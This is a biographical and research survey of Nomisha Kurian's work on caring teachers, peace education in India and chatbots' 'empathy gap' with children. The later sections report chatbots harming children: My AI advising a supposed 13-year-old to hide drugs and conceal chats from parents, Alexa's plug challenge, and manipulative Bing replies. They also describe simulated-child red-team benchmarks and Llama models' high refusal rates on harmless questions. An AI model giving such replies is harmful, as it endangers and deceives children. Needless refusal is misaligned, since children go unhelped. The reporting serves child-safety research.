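# Nomisha Kurian: Academic Career and Research on Children, Care and AI

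## Who is Nomisha Kurian, and where did Kurian train and work?

Nomisha Kurian is an education researcher at the University of Warwick, in England, who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects children and how developers should design it for them. She trained at the University of Cambridge, where her early research concerned care, violence and poverty in Indian schools. Her best-known work is a 2024 paper in the journal *Learning, Media and Technology* on the "empathy gap" in chatbots, her term for the mismatch between a chatbot's fluent, caring-sounding replies and its failure to understand what a child needs. Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, lists CNN, BBC Radio and The Guardian among the outlets that have covered her work. Kurian (2025) followed the paper with *Introducing “Developmentally Aligned Design”*, which gives educators a framework for matching AI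 to children's stages of development. She has also advised public bodies and charities, including UNICEF and the child-protection charity NSPCC, on child-safe AI.

### Degrees at Cambridge and a year at Yale

Kurian studied Education at Cambridge for both a BA and an MPhil, a master's degree. She wrote in her *Splash Biography*, a profile for Yale Splash, that she had finished both degrees before going to Yale. Yale Splash is a programme in which Yale students teach school pupils. She spent the 2018–19 academic year at Yale as a Charles and Julia Henry Fellow.

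Kurian's fellowship from the Henry Fund was a year of study and research at Yale, not a staff post or a degree course. The fund, which operates under the 1927 will of the child-welfare campaigner Lady Julia Henry, sends students from British and Irish universities to Harvard or Yale as special or visiting students. Yale's Department of Sociology hosted her, and according to the Cambridge Department of Sociology, where she later worked, she drew on international human rights law to devise a framework for protecting marginalised children from bullying. Some later biographies shorten this to research on "child rights law", which could suggest legal training, but her degrees are all in education.

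While at Yale, she also taught a course for middle-school pupils in February and March 2019 on what psychologists have learned about staying mentally healthy. That April, she gave a discussion class on the same theme twice in one day.

Kurian's early specialism was peace education, meaning teaching and school practice intended to reduce violence and build fair, non-violent relationships. At the 2019 conference of the Comparative and International Education Society in San Francisco, she presented a study of an Indian school that was trying to build a culture of peace. She published it as *‘Kindness isn’t important, we need to be scared’* (2020). According to the article's author note, the society's Peace Education group gave her its "Best Student Award" for the presentation. The Cambridge Department of Sociology lists a "Best Paper" prize from the same group, which is probably the same award.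 In the article Kurian thanked Hilary Cremin, a Cambridge specialist in peace education, for guidance throughout the fieldwork, so the two had apparently worked together before Cremin became her doctoral supervisor.

Kurian probably began her doctorate in the autumn of 2019, since the Faculty of Education described her as a third-year PhD student when she won a prize in 2022. By 2020 she was at Cambridge's Research for Equitable Access and Learning (REAL) Centre, according to a blog post she wrote with Sethi and Das about Indian children during the COVID-19 lockdown. Cremin supervised her thesis, and Wolfson College, Cambridge, sponsored it. The university's repository dates the thesis to 1 October 2022.

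In her 2022 thesis, *Where there is a caring teacher, there is a compassionate school*, Kurian examined how children aged 11 to 14 living in poverty in Mumbai experienced school and their teachers. She started from the ethic of care, the philosopher Nel Noddings's view that education rests on relationships in which the learner feels noticed and responded to. Her subject was child wellbeing, which covers both how a child feels (hedonic wellbeing) and whether the child is flourishing (eudaimonic wellbeing).

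Besides Cremin, Kurian has credited two other Cambridge academics with shaping her thinking in these years. Ros McLellan, her adviser, works on wellbeing, and Nidhi Singal works on inclusion. Kurian also co-chaired research groups in both of her fields, first the Cambridge Peace and Education Research Group and then a university group on wellbeing and inclusion.

### Teaching for wider access, and the awards

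While working on her doctorate, Kurian also taught school pupils in Britain. The teaching aimed to attract students from backgrounds where few people go to university, which British universities call "widening participation." It played a large part in her winning the two prizes that her later biographies cite most often.

For The Brilliant Club, a charity that gives pupils a taste of university-style study, she designed and taught her own courses to pupils aged 9 to 15 in Wales, London, Cambridge and Hertfordshire. For the Cambridge Admissions Office, she mentored state-school pupils from low-income families across the United Kingdom. Between the two, she worked with over 200 pupils in three years, according to the Cambridge Faculty of Education's *Faculty student’s widening participation work wins award for socially impactful research*.

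Some of the courses drew directly on Kurian's research, and she wrote 100-page course handbooks on young people's wellbeing. She also taught English literature through the role of nature in storytelling, and history through the Windrush generation of Caribbean migrants to Britain. Part of her work was preparing pupils for Cambridge interviews, a kind of conversation they had not had at school. She explained that a tutor may ask a question to see how the applicant approaches it, without expecting a perfect answer. Most of the pupils would be the first in their families to go to university, and they had told her they were unsure whether they belonged there. Kurian connected the mentoring with the theme of her thesis, saying that "even one supportive adult can alter the trajectory of a child's life".

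The published evidence that the courses worked is anecdotal. The Faculty described a nine-year-old who had lost interest in lessons but had written and printed her own novel by the end of Kurian's course. Her reading, spelling and grammar scores improved, and her teachers said she had started to raise her hand in class. The Faculty did not compare participants with similar pupils who had not taken a course, or report how many participants later applied to university.

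For this work Kurian won a 2022 award from the Cambridge Society for the Application of Research (CSAR), a charity that encourages research on practical problems and gives annual prizes to PhD students whose research is already in use. The society chose 12 winners from over 260 applications. Most winners come from science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and Kurian was the first from the Faculty of Education. Her statement, which the society published in CSAR's *Nomisha Kurian*, covers over 400 hours of fieldwork in India and a policy framework for meeting poor children's needs at school, as well as 14 mentoring projects with over 100 pupils in two years. The Faculty's count of pupils is higher, but it covers a longer period.

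Kurian's later biographies list a "Cambridge Applied Research Award", which is almost certainly the CSAR award without the society's name. The Cambridge Department of Sociology described her as the first Education researcher to win it, and quoted its purpose as "outstanding research with real world application". The Faculty had similarly described the CSAR award as a prize for "outstanding research with clear application" that no Education student had won before. The department's list of her honours has one entry for the two names. Internet Matters calls it the "University of Cambridge Applied Research Award", which wrongly attributes a charity's prize to the university.

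The second award came from the University of Cambridge. Kurian was one of five winners in the PhD category of its Vice-Chancellor's Social Impact Awards, which honour students for contributions to society. The university cited the same teaching in widening-participation projects for over 200 low-income and state-school children, some of them in the most deprived neighbourhoods in the country. The announcement gives no year, but another winner's entry mentions a prize from 2022–23, which suggests 2023. The university still called Kurian a PhD candidate then, so the October 2022 date on the thesis may be the date of submission rather than of the degree.

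Kurian won both prizes as a doctoral student, largely for one programme of work with disadvantaged pupils. Neither was for AI research, although the biographies that now cite them mostly introduce her as a researcher of AI and childhood. The Cambridge Department of Sociology also lists a Cambridge Mary Hesse Award but gives no date or reason for it.

### Posts at Cambridge and the move to Warwick

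After her doctorate, Kurian moved from the Faculty of Education to the Department of Sociology as Teaching Associate in Digital Sociology, the branch of sociology that studies digital technology and social life. Teaching associates at Cambridge mainly teach and examine, often on fixed-term contracts. The University of Cambridge's advertisement *Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)* (2025) lists a salary of £35,608 to £46,049 a year for helping to teach and examine a single master's course in a different part of the university. Kurian's terms may have differed.

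By this time she was working on AI. On 26 March 2024 she gave an online talk on the empathy gap for the University of Edinburgh's Centre for Research in Digital Education. The centre's *Recording available* (2024) introduces her as a member of the Cambridge sociology department. Her work on AI uses the terms "large language model" (LLM) and "anthropomorphism". An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, and current chatbots are built on such models. Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human feelings, intentions or understanding to something that is not human. In the talk, Kurian treated it as one of the main dangers that chatbots pose to children.

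Churchill College's *Dr Nomisha Kurian* lists her as a Postdoctoral By-Fellow from 2023, a position she held alongside her university post. Cambridge colleges are self-governing bodies within the university, and a by-fellow is an associate member who belongs to a college's academic community but lacks the standing of a full fellow. Under the current terms in Churchill College's *Academic Vacancies*, by-fellows receive no stipend and have no formal teaching duties, but they can claim up to £1,000 a year in research expenses and dine in college. They must already hold a salaried postdoctoral post or a personal fellowship. The appointment lasts up to three years and depends on continued employment at the university. If the same rules applied to those who started in 2023, Kurian's by-fellowship ended when she left Cambridge, and would otherwise have run out during 2026.

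Her third Cambridge affiliation was as an associate fellow at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which researches AI and its consequences. Several biographies from this period combine her titles as "Teaching Associate and Associate Fellow at the Cambridge Leverhulme Centre", which suggests that the centre employed her to teach. However, her full job title and her introduction in Edinburgh place the teaching post in Sociology. Kurian has said she held "two postdoctoral positions" at Cambridge, without naming them. One is presumably the teaching post, and the other may be the by-fellowship.

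Kurian's main post is now at Warwick, where she is an assistant professor. An author note from The Portobello Bookshop gives her subject there as Education Studies, so the move also took her back from a sociology department to her own discipline. When Cambridge announced the empathy gap paper on 15 July 2024, in *AI Chatbots have shown they have an ‘empathy gap’* (2024), its Faculty of Education described her as "now based in the Department of Sociology". She spoke of Warwick as her current university in a February 2026 interview, ReadingZone's *Dr Nomisha Kurian explores AI developments in Think Big* (2026), so the Warwick appointment began between those dates. The biographies that mention it, including *Dr Nomisha Kurian* from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), don't give a starting date.

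Kurian's move from Cambridge to Warwick is easy to miss. She remains an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre, and older pages that describe her as a Cambridge teaching associate are still online. She is also an associate of the Edinburgh centre that hosted the 2024 talk. The title of the children's book that prompted the interview adds to the confusion. Nosy Crow published it as *University of Cambridge: Think Big: Artificial Intelligence* on 12 February 2026, when Kurian was already working at Warwick.

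## What did the research on kindness, peace education and children's wellbeing find?

Before she turned to AI, Kurian mostly studied what caring teachers can do for children whose troubles begin outside school. She found that a teacher's care matters a great deal to poor children, but that it faces obstacles in violence at home, child labour and some pupils' belief that they learn better when frightened. Her evidence comes mainly from interviews with small groups of teachers and children in India.

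### Three cases from a school that taught peace

Kurian did the fieldwork for *‘Kindness isn’t important, we need to be scared’* (2020), her first piece of research, as a master's student. Little research existed on the frustrations and moral dilemmas that teachers outside the West face in peace education. To help fill this gap, she interviewed eight teachers and four pupils at an Indian school that was trying to build a culture of peace.

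Cremin, Aryoubi and colleagues used five personal accounts to examine the ethics of fieldwork in *Post-abyssal ethics in education research in settings of conflict and crisis* (2021). In one of them, Kurian described the school. Posters on the walls told pupils that "every child is special". The principal kept her door open, and children kept coming in to share a joy or a secret. Kurian thought it was a dream school and expected her findings to fit together smoothly.

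Kurian analysed the interviews using grounded theory, in which the researcher builds an explanation from the data instead of testing a hypothesis chosen in advance. The researcher labels short passages of each interview, compares passages that share a label, and merges the labels into broader categories. This method suits subjects with little existing research, but it depends heavily on judgement, because someone else might label the same passage differently. She put the study's data on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, so others can check her interpretation.

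In the first of Kurian's three cases, a teacher responds to a pupil who had witnessed domestic violence. The victim is probably Rukmini, whom Kurian describes in her personal account as a woman "harmed behind closed doors". The school could teach the pupil about non-violence, but its peace education did not reach the person committing the violence. The abuse was happening in a home, where a teacher has little authority and stigma discourages people from speaking.

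In the second case, a teacher tried to help an abused child labourer, almost certainly the girl Kurian calls Maya. Maya was eight and worked as a maid in the home of one of the school's pupils, where someone slapped her for "stealing" food. Kurian used the case to ask how far peace education can tackle inequality built into a society, and she warned that the field might reproduce the exclusion it opposes. Maya's position suggests how that could happen, since she worked as a servant in the home of a child whose school taught peace.

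The teachers had no social workers, doctors or police whom they could trust to step in. Cremin and colleagues link this to a wider shortage, citing World Health Organization figures of 72 mental health workers per 100,000 people in high-income countries, while in low-income countries there can be fewer than one. India is a middle-income country, so these figures show the general pattern rather than the conditions around this school.

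The third case gave the study its title. Three 11-year-old boys, whom Kurian calls Matthew, Mikhail and Rajesh, told her they did not need the kindness the school offered. Their previous schools had taught them that they needed to be beaten and frightened to get better grades. Kurian argued that economic pressure and the legacy of the past can lead children to justify violence against their own bodies. She also ruled out overcrowding, a common explanation. Teachers in some Indian schools use physical punishment to control classes of up to 125 pupils, but Kurian noted that this school did not have that problem.

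The boys' case is harder for peace education than Rukmini's or Maya's, because the obstacle those two faced lay outside the school, while the boys brought theirs into the classroom. It is also difficult for the ethic of care, because Noddings holds that caring is complete only when the person receiving it recognises it as care, and these boys believed kindness would not help them.

The boys were probably three of the four pupils whom Kurian interviewed, so the striking title is based on very few children, all of whom had come from harsher schools. Twelve interviews at one school are enough to show that committed teachers can run into these obstacles, and to refute the assumption that children will welcome gentler teaching once a school offers it. They cannot show how many Indian pupils think as the boys did, or whether the school's approach reduced violence, which would require measurements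 over time or a comparison with similar schools. Kurian drew a modest conclusion. She still held that "care matters, even when it can't help but stumble", but she asked peace educators to be more self-critical and pay more attention to local conditions.

### Ethics, resilience and the voices missing from the field

Kurian also wrote that she was "devastated" at being unable to help the people she interviewed. She felt that, as a neutral interviewer, she could only say things like "I see" or "Tell me more". The ethics forms she had completed for her university had not prepared her for this.

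Researchers who learn that a participant is in danger are normally expected to refer that person to a support service. Kurian had read Indian ethical guidelines before she started, but people at the school did not see the local services as a real source of help. Cremin and colleagues discussed her experience alongside those of researchers who had worked in Afghanistan, Jordan and Lebanon, and argued that universities rely too heavily on forms that students complete before fieldwork. They wanted universities to review ethics and risk throughout a project, prepare students for the emotional strain, and consider what researchers should do when they have nowhere to refer a participant.

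The "post-abyssal" in their title comes from the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos. He describes an "abyssal line" between the knowledge of the global North, which counts as valid, and that of the global South, which the North dismisses as ignorance. (The terms refer roughly to richer countries and poorer ones, many of them former colonies.) De Sousa Santos rejects neutrality and wants researchers to share in the struggles of the people they study. This approach would have freed Kurian to do more than listen, but participants may change what they tell an interviewer who has taken a side. Cremin and colleagues drew on five recollections of their own and acknowledged that such a small study could not supply the answers.

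Another of the five accounts concerns the word "resilience". Basma Hajir, a Syrian researcher, had written about the resilience of young Syrians, and a journal reviewer objected that such work was toxic in places of conflict. The usual complaint is that praising people for coping excuses those who caused the harm. The reviewer suggested writing instead about young people's "agency" to confront violent structures. Hajir refused, and she and her co-authors replied that "agency" is no kinder, because it makes people trapped in a war responsible for ending the conditions behind it. This is a good argument against "agency", but it does not answer the original complaint about "resilience", since both words can shift a burden onto the victims. Kurian joined Hajir and a third author, Clarke-Habibi, in a separate article defending research on resilience.

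The Cambridge Department of Sociology lists two more pieces by Kurian on how researchers treat people in poorer countries. One, written with Singal, reviews the literature on ethical research with young people in sub-Saharan Africa. The other, a 2019 article with Kevin Kester, an education scholar then working in South Korea, examines whose experience peace education draws on. Kurian and Kester analysed interviews with 13 peace educators from Latin America, Asia and Africa, who described discrimination in their careers, tension between cultures in the classroom, and professional disadvantage in a field that favours some languages over others.

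Kurian and Kester interpreted these accounts partly through "cultural violence", the peace researcher Johan Galtung's term for beliefs and norms that make other kinds of violence seem acceptable. They cautioned that other educators from the global South might have different experiences. The term also fits the beliefs of the three boys at the Indian school, who had learned to see beatings as reasonable in return for good grades.

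### What poor children in Mumbai said about their teachers

The kindness study included twice as many teachers as children. In her doctorate, *Where there is a caring teacher, there is a compassionate school*, Kurian gave priority to the children's views. Researchers had produced many statistics about children in poverty in developing countries, but far less work on how poor Indian children see their own wellbeing. Because Kurian saw poverty as a matter of relationships as well as money, she concentrated on how teachers treated the children.

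Kurian held semi-structured interviews with children aged 11 to 14 at a Mumbai school, using prepared questions but following up on what a child raised. She included the children's artwork to give them another way to express themselves, and interviewed teachers for a second view of the same relationships. Because many of the subjects were painful, she used a trauma-informed design, which aims to avoid causing participants further distress. Her abstract describes the research as small in scale and does not give the number of participants.

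She used interpretative phenomenological analysis, in which the researcher closely studies how each person makes sense of an experience, one case at a time, before looking for themes that several people share. This method stays closer to the individual than grounded theory, which aims at a general explanation of a process. Researchers who use it usually choose small samples, because such detailed reading would be impossible with hundreds of interviews.

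Kurian interpreted what she heard by combining Noddings's ethic of care, the distinction between hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing, and the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner's social-ecological model. In Bronfenbrenner's model, a child develops within nested surroundings, from the family and classroom out to public institutions and the wider culture.

Suppose a girl's family loses its home. A researcher using Bronfenbrenner's model would consider the family's situation and the city's housing, and one using the ethic of care would consider how her teacher treats her the next morning. The two kinds of wellbeing are how she feels that day and whether she goes on learning and growing. Kurian believed her study was the first to combine all three ideas.

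Kurian built each chapter of findings around the story of one hardship. The hardships included the death of a parent or other caregiver, forced displacement, homelessness, bullying and illness, as well as child marriage and gender-based abuse, which can affect successive generations. For each one, the children described how teachers had protected them or made things worse. She concluded that everyday relationships at school can reinforce the harm poverty does or help undo it.

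Kurian drew five themes from the children's accounts. The first, deep listening, is the closest to Noddings's idea of care. Whole-family engagement extends the school's concern to the adults at home. The teacher in the domestic violence case had struggled at this boundary between school and home. Creativity and self-expression give children ways to communicate what is hard to tell a teacher directly, much as the artwork did in the research.

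The fourth theme, spaces of sanctuary, is about school as a safe place for children who may not have one elsewhere. Kurian also wrote a 2022 book chapter, "School as a Sanctuary", on trauma-informed care in high-poverty schools. The fifth, a strengths-based lens, means starting from what a child can do rather than what the child lacks. It carries the same risk as "resilience", because admiring a child's strengths can distract from the child's poverty. Kurian tried to guard against this by tying wellbeing to equity and social justice.

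*My teachers didn't notice* (Kurian, 2020), a blog post from her doctoral years, shows why listening mattered so much to her. It tells the story of Jamlo Makdam, a 12-year-old labourer who died after India's lockdown of March 2020 halted public transport. Jamlo had walked about 93 miles in three days towards her home village and collapsed an hour short of it. She was one of millions of children displaced by the lockdown, and Kurian used her story to introduce an argument for trauma-informed teaching. Although no teacher could have prevented Jamlo's death, a teacher can at least notice what has happened to a displaced child who reaches the classroom.

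The thesis is good evidence of what these children valued in a teacher and what hurt them, but weaker evidence that teachers change the course of children's wellbeing and achievement. A child who recovers after a bereavement may credit a kind teacher when a supportive relative mattered more, and researchers cannot separate the two effects from interviews alone. They could test this by training teachers at some schools in the five themes and comparing their pupils with those at similar schools without the training.

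The children in the thesis also seem to disagree with the three boys, who thought kindness unimportant. Both findings can be true, because the boys were judging kindness by its effect on their grades, while the children in Mumbai were describing support during bereavement, illness or homelessness. The samples are too small to show which attitude is more common.

### Doubts about empathy

Kurian's article *Empathy* (2019) is about development education, which teaches pupils about poverty and inequality in developing countries. She criticised writing that presents empathy as simple or as the inevitable result of such lessons, using narratives of African poverty as her example. An unsigned draft posted for open review, *Empathising with the Other*, has a nearly identical abstract and is almost certainly an earlier version. It reviews other people's research and reports no new data.

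In the draft, Kurian defined empathy as understanding another person's perspective and position, through thought, feeling or both. Oxfam had asked in a report why a child in England should not learn to empathise with a flood victim in the Indian state of Orissa. Kurian answered that the two children do not meet as equals, because the English child has already learned from colonial history and charity advertising to see the other as helpless. In a 2006 study by Brown, British pupils summed up their link with a South African school by saying, "We give them money, they take it."

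Kurian cited Tallon's 2012 research as evidence that empathy is not inevitable. In that research, a teacher taught a class about water shortages in Niger, hoping the pupils would raise money. They felt sorry for the people there but were reluctant to act, and Tallon noted that the lesson had given no Nigerien point of view. One boy told Tallon he felt no empathy because he thought charities staged their pictures of suffering children. Kurian saw this as independent thinking that a class could discuss, not as a failure by the boy or the teacher.

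Kurian wanted to keep empathy as an ideal, but she also wanted pupils to see people in poverty as complex individuals (nuance) and to examine their own place in an unequal world (self-reflexivity). For nuance, she cited Borowski's 2012 study of a Leeds programme in which African postgraduates visited primary schools. Before the visits, over 70% of the pupils believed that no Africans owned mobile phones. Afterwards, over 90% knew that phones existed in Africa. These figures show that the visits corrected a factual mistake, but they do not measure empathy.

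For self-reflexivity, Kurian used Megan Boler's idea of "passive empathy", in which people imagine themselves in another's place and feel moved, but never ask whether they have any part in the injustice. Vanessa Andreotti, a theorist of development education on whom Kurian relied heavily, had argued that empathy tends to suppress difference because it looks for common ground. Kurian disagreed, arguing that taking another person's perspective includes understanding why that person is different.

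Kurian acknowledged a related danger, that empathy can make pupils think they fully understand people whose lives they hardly know. This concern was about human understanding, whereas her later "empathy gap" concerns chatbots.

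## How did Kurian come to study children's conversations with AI?

Kurian began studying AI by looking at technology that might help children she was already writing about, such as refugees. In 2023 she published on the uses and dangers of such technology, and in 2024 she made her best-known argument, that children readily confide in chatbots that do not understand them. Other researchers have since found that language models often give harmful replies to simulated children, though nobody yet knows how often real children come to harm.

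### From refugee learners to robot companions

Kurian's interest in AI dates from at least 2022, when she gave a talk at UNESCO's Forum on Artificial Intelligence and Education. The Cambridge Department of Sociology links the forum with her writing on technology that supports the wellbeing of refugee and trauma-affected children. She continued this subject in "My digital dreamkeeper", a 2023 piece on refugee learners for Harvard University. Harvard had published her post on displaced children in India in 2020.

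Kurian also wrote about disability, and two of her 2023 blog posts are on technology that includes disabled people. In *Toddlers and Robots?* (2023), an article for human rights educators, she examined socially assistive robots, which keep people company or support their wellbeing by imitating human behaviour. These robots often look endearing and invite trust. Kurian discussed what they mean for young children with disabilities, including issues of surveillance, data privacy, discrimination and the effects on social and emotional development. The benefits and risks are hard to separate because a robot has to watch and listen to a child to respond.

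In "My robot friend", a 2023 essay for the *Sociological Review*, Kurian accepted that AI companions clearly appeal to children but asked about the "darker ethical issues". The same year, she used the term "empathy gap" in the title of an article for *Contemporary Issues in Early Childhood*. The article discussed the risk that conversational AI poses to young children's wellbeing and the ethical questions this raises for early education and care.

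All these pieces date from one year, so they do not show a simple turn from hope to worry. A 2024 book chapter combines the new subject with peace education, discussing how to teach about peace and human rights through digital storytelling, games and AI. The children's ages changed more clearly, from the 11- to 14-year-olds Kurian interviewed for her thesis to the toddlers and other very young children in much of her early writing on AI.

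Kurian's biographies from this period describe her as a specialist in child wellbeing who was now examining how AI affects young children. They present AI as a new influence on child wellbeing but do not explain why she began studying it. A closer link to her school research is possible, but this is an inference. The three boys who dismissed kindness did not recognise the care their school offered, while a child who trusts a chatbot may make the opposite mistake and see care where nobody is offering it. The Cambridge Faculty of Education's account of the 2024 paper said that Kurian based her analysis on computer science and child development, and did not mention Noddings or the fieldwork in India.

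The Faculty also said that Kurian did the research for that paper "while completing a PhD". This is hard to reconcile with the date on her thesis, October 2022, because one of the paper's main cases is from 2023. She may have begun the research earlier, or the degree may still have been pending. She already had a job by then. Her author note for *Toddlers and Robots?* lists her as a Teaching Associate at the Faculty of Education, apparently before she took the similar post in Sociology.

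### The argument of "No, Alexa, no!"

Kurian's 2024 paper, whose title begins "No, Alexa, no!", starts from the premise that children are much more likely than adults to treat a chatbot as human, and more inclined to confide sensitive information to it. She drew on research in which children disclosed more about their mental health to a friendly-looking robot than to an adult, and argued that the lifelike design of many chatbots encourages the same trust. She acknowledged that a human-sounding chatbot is more engaging and easier to understand, but argued that a child will struggle to distinguish its human-sounding speech from an ability to form an emotional bond.

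*Do AI Companions Understand?* (McStay and Bakir, 2026) offers some support for this first step. In a survey of 1,009 UK teenagers aged 13 to 18 who used AI companions, most said that the companions understand. However, these teenagers had already chosen to use companions and were older than the children who concerned Kurian most.

Her second step is about the technology. Because language models only produce likely text, some researchers call them "stochastic parrots", meaning that they imitate language without necessarily understanding it. Models handle emotion similarly. If a message resembles others that drew sympathy, the likely reply is sympathetic, whether or not that suits the person who wrote it. Kurian concluded that chatbots may deal poorly with the abstract, emotional and unpredictable parts of a conversation. Conversations with children are harder for chatbots because children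 are still learning to speak and write, and often use unusual or ambiguous phrases.

The danger is that a chatbot can misunderstand a child who trusts it. Suppose a six-year-old whose grandmother has died types that she wants to go where Grandma went. A teacher who knew the family would ask what she meant, but a chatbot might cheerfully suggest planning a trip. An adult would notice the mistake and discount the reply, but a child who thinks of the chatbot as a friend might take it seriously or feel hurt. Adults may not notice such an exchange, since children's use of chatbots is often poorly monitored. The Faculty cited a survey by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, in which 50% of students aged 12 to 18 had used ChatGPT for school but only 26% of parents knew their child had done so.

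In the abstract for her March 2024 talk, in the University of Edinburgh's *AI's empathy gap*, Kurian named the same two dangers, anthropomorphism and the flaws of language processing. But the term "empathy gap" can mean two things. In the Faculty's account, it mainly means that chatbots respond badly to what children say and need. In Internet Matters' *How to decide if an AI tool is safe and helpful*, a guide for parents almost certainly by Kurian, it means that AI can mimic empathy without feeling emotions. Better models could narrow the first gap, but better replies alone would not close the second, and more convincing replies might make it harder for a child to notice.

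### Three incidents and 28 questions

Kurian analysed reported cases in which AI systems had responded badly to children, or to adults posing as children, and interpreted them using research on language models and child development. She did not run an experiment or observe children using chatbots.

The title comes from a 2021 case in which Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, told a 10-year-old girl to touch a live electrical plug with a coin. She had asked for a challenge, and her mother shouted "No, Alexa, no!" In 2023, adult researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl tested My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. It gave them tips on losing her virginity to a 31-year-old, hiding alcohol and drugs, and concealing Snapchat conversations from her parents. In a third case, Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave aggressive and manipulative replies to a user asking about cinema screenings. Kurian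 argued that such replies, which adults might find funny, could confuse and distress a child who trusted the chatbot.

These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because journalists report only the alarming conversations. Some cases also support the argument better than others. Alexa did not run on a conversational language model in 2021. It found the dare on the web and read it out, so the failure was more like an unfiltered search than a misjudged reply. My AI is a better example of a language model failing, but the testers were adults, so it is unclear whether a child would have trusted the advice. The Faculty did not say whether the person talking to Bing was a child.

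Amazon and Snapchat added safety measures afterwards. Kurian objected to companies correcting themselves only after putting children at risk. Her alternative is "child-safe AI", in which developers consider children's safety throughout the design process. They would work with teachers, child-safety experts and young people from the start, and assess a product before releasing it, because young children cannot be relied on to report bad experiences. She thought that companies in a commercial race might otherwise lack guidance on their youngest users.

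To make this practical, Kurian wrote 28 questions for teachers, researchers, parents, policymakers and developers to ask about a new AI tool. They cover matters such as:

- How well does the chatbot understand and interpret children's speech patterns?
- Does it have content filters?
- Does it have built-in monitoring?
- Does it encourage a child to seek help from a responsible adult on sensitive issues?

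A school could answer the question about filters from a product's documentation. The question about speech patterns is harder to answer, because someone would have to test the chatbot on the language of children of different ages and decide what counts as good enough.

Kurian said the question is about making AI safe enough for children to get the most value from it, "not about banning children from using AI". Her examples of good uses were personalised learning companions and machine learning that helps reunite missing children with their families.

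### Press coverage and criticism

The paper received international coverage, much of which closely followed Cambridge's announcement. Kurian's remark that children are "probably AI's most overlooked stakeholders" appeared in both *The empathy gap in AI chatbots* on IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, and *New study proposes child safe framework for AI* in The Sector, a publication for Australian early-childhood workers.

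Some of the coverage went further than her evidence. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reported in *AI Chatbox Alexa, My AI And Bing Show Signs Of 'Empathy Gap'* that such chatbots had "frequently" shown signs of the gap, although a set of known incidents cannot establish frequency. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the study in its public monitor of AI incidents under the title *AI Chatbots' Empathy Gap Poses Risks to Children*. The entry's AI-generated text classes the Alexa case as an incident involving "real physical harm (or near-harm)". The OECD does not present these entries as its official view, and this one adds no new event to those Kurian had analysed.

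Published criticism of the paper is hard to find, as is any reply from Kurian. Daswin De Silva, an AI researcher at La Trobe University in Australia, gave a favourable outside comment in Futurism's *No, Alexa, no!*, where he said he thought regulation would help people enjoy the benefits of AI. Research citing the paper includes *LLMs and Childhood Safety* (2025), which proposes a protection framework, and *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for conversations between children and language models. These citations show that the paper reached people building safety tests, but not that its argument is correct.

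### Tests with simulated children

Systematic tests can show how often models give harmful replies better than individual incidents can. Rath, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety for Children*, tested six language models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 2. They used GPT-4 to invent 560 child users with varied personalities and interests, 40 for each of 14 kinds of harm. Another model, chosen because it was less censored, then played each child in a conversation of up to five turns and tried to draw out harmful replies. GPT-4o judged the results.

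Even the safest models, from the Llama family, gave at least one harmful reply in 29.6% of conversations, and GPT-4o had the highest rate of the six. But the Llama models also often refused to answer. Rath and colleagues divided each model's refusal rate by its share of harmless conversations, which gave over 60% for both Llama models and about 20% for GPT-4o. A chatbot that refuses so often may leave a child's reasonable questions unanswered.

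The researchers repeated the procedure with simulated adults. Averaged over the 14 categories, about 42% of the conversations with simulated children contained a harmful reply, compared with about 15% for adults. The difference varied widely by subject:

| Kind of harm | Simulated children | Simulated adults |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 75.4% | 16.7% |
| Regulated goods and services, such as alcohol and gambling | 71.3% | 30.0% |
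| Self-harm | 55.4% | 28.8% |
| Family problems | 30.4% | 5.8% |
| Content that stigmatises or ignores LGBTQ people | 12.1% | 6.7% |

This supports Kurian's view that safeguards that work for adults can fail children. It is weaker evidence for the empathy gap itself, because Rath and colleagues measured harmful content, not whether a model understood a child. The difference may also partly reflect a stricter standard for children, since a reply about alcohol can be acceptable for an adult but harmful for a child.

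The percentages also do not estimate what happens in ordinary use, because the simulated children were trying to provoke harmful replies. Rath and colleagues did not check their results with real children. They tested only in English, and GPT-4o was both a judge and one of the models tested. All six models date from 2023 or 2024, and developers have since released several newer generations.

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) came closer to Kurian's concern. Its benchmark, KIDBench, uses realistic questions from children aged 7 to 11, and a language model scores the replies against a rubric based on developmental psychology. The researchers asked the questions with no sign of the user's age, with hints that a child was writing, and with the age stated. Hints raised the scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%.

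Some of the failure comes from missing information, since a model can respond more suitably when hints or a stated age indicate that the user is a child. This suggests that developers can reduce the gap, which fits Kurian's emphasis on design. But these cues do not solve the whole problem. Arif and colleagues found uneven results across languages and countries, and in longer conversations with a simulated child, quality fell by as much as 0.959 points on a five-point scale. Rath and colleagues had also found that the first harmful reply most often came in the third turn. Long conversations matter for Kurian's argument because a child who confides in a chatbot is unlikely to stop after one question.

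### How many children confide in chatbots

How much these failures matter also depends on how children use chatbots. Eight in ten UK children now use them, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, published on 24 November 2026 by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Ofcom also reported that both groups are turning to chatbots for companionship.

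Only a minority of children who use chatbots use them for companionship. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), from the Irish online-safety organisation Children of the Digital Age, reports on an Ofcom survey of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. Of the children who went online, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Among those users, 53% had used one for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to, which works out at about 7% of children online. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* instead reports the 81% figure for children aged 11 to 17, and adds that 35% of child users used chatbots daily.

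Ofcom's figures do not show a clear rise in this kind of use. In an earlier 2026 report, covered by the technology news site DIGIT, 11% of children aged 8 to 17 said they turned to AI for friendship or conversation, but the two questions were worded differently, so the results are not directly comparable. The earlier report also found that few children questioned the accuracy of what AI told them, which is a reason to take Kurian's point about misplaced trust seriously even when a child only wants help with homework.

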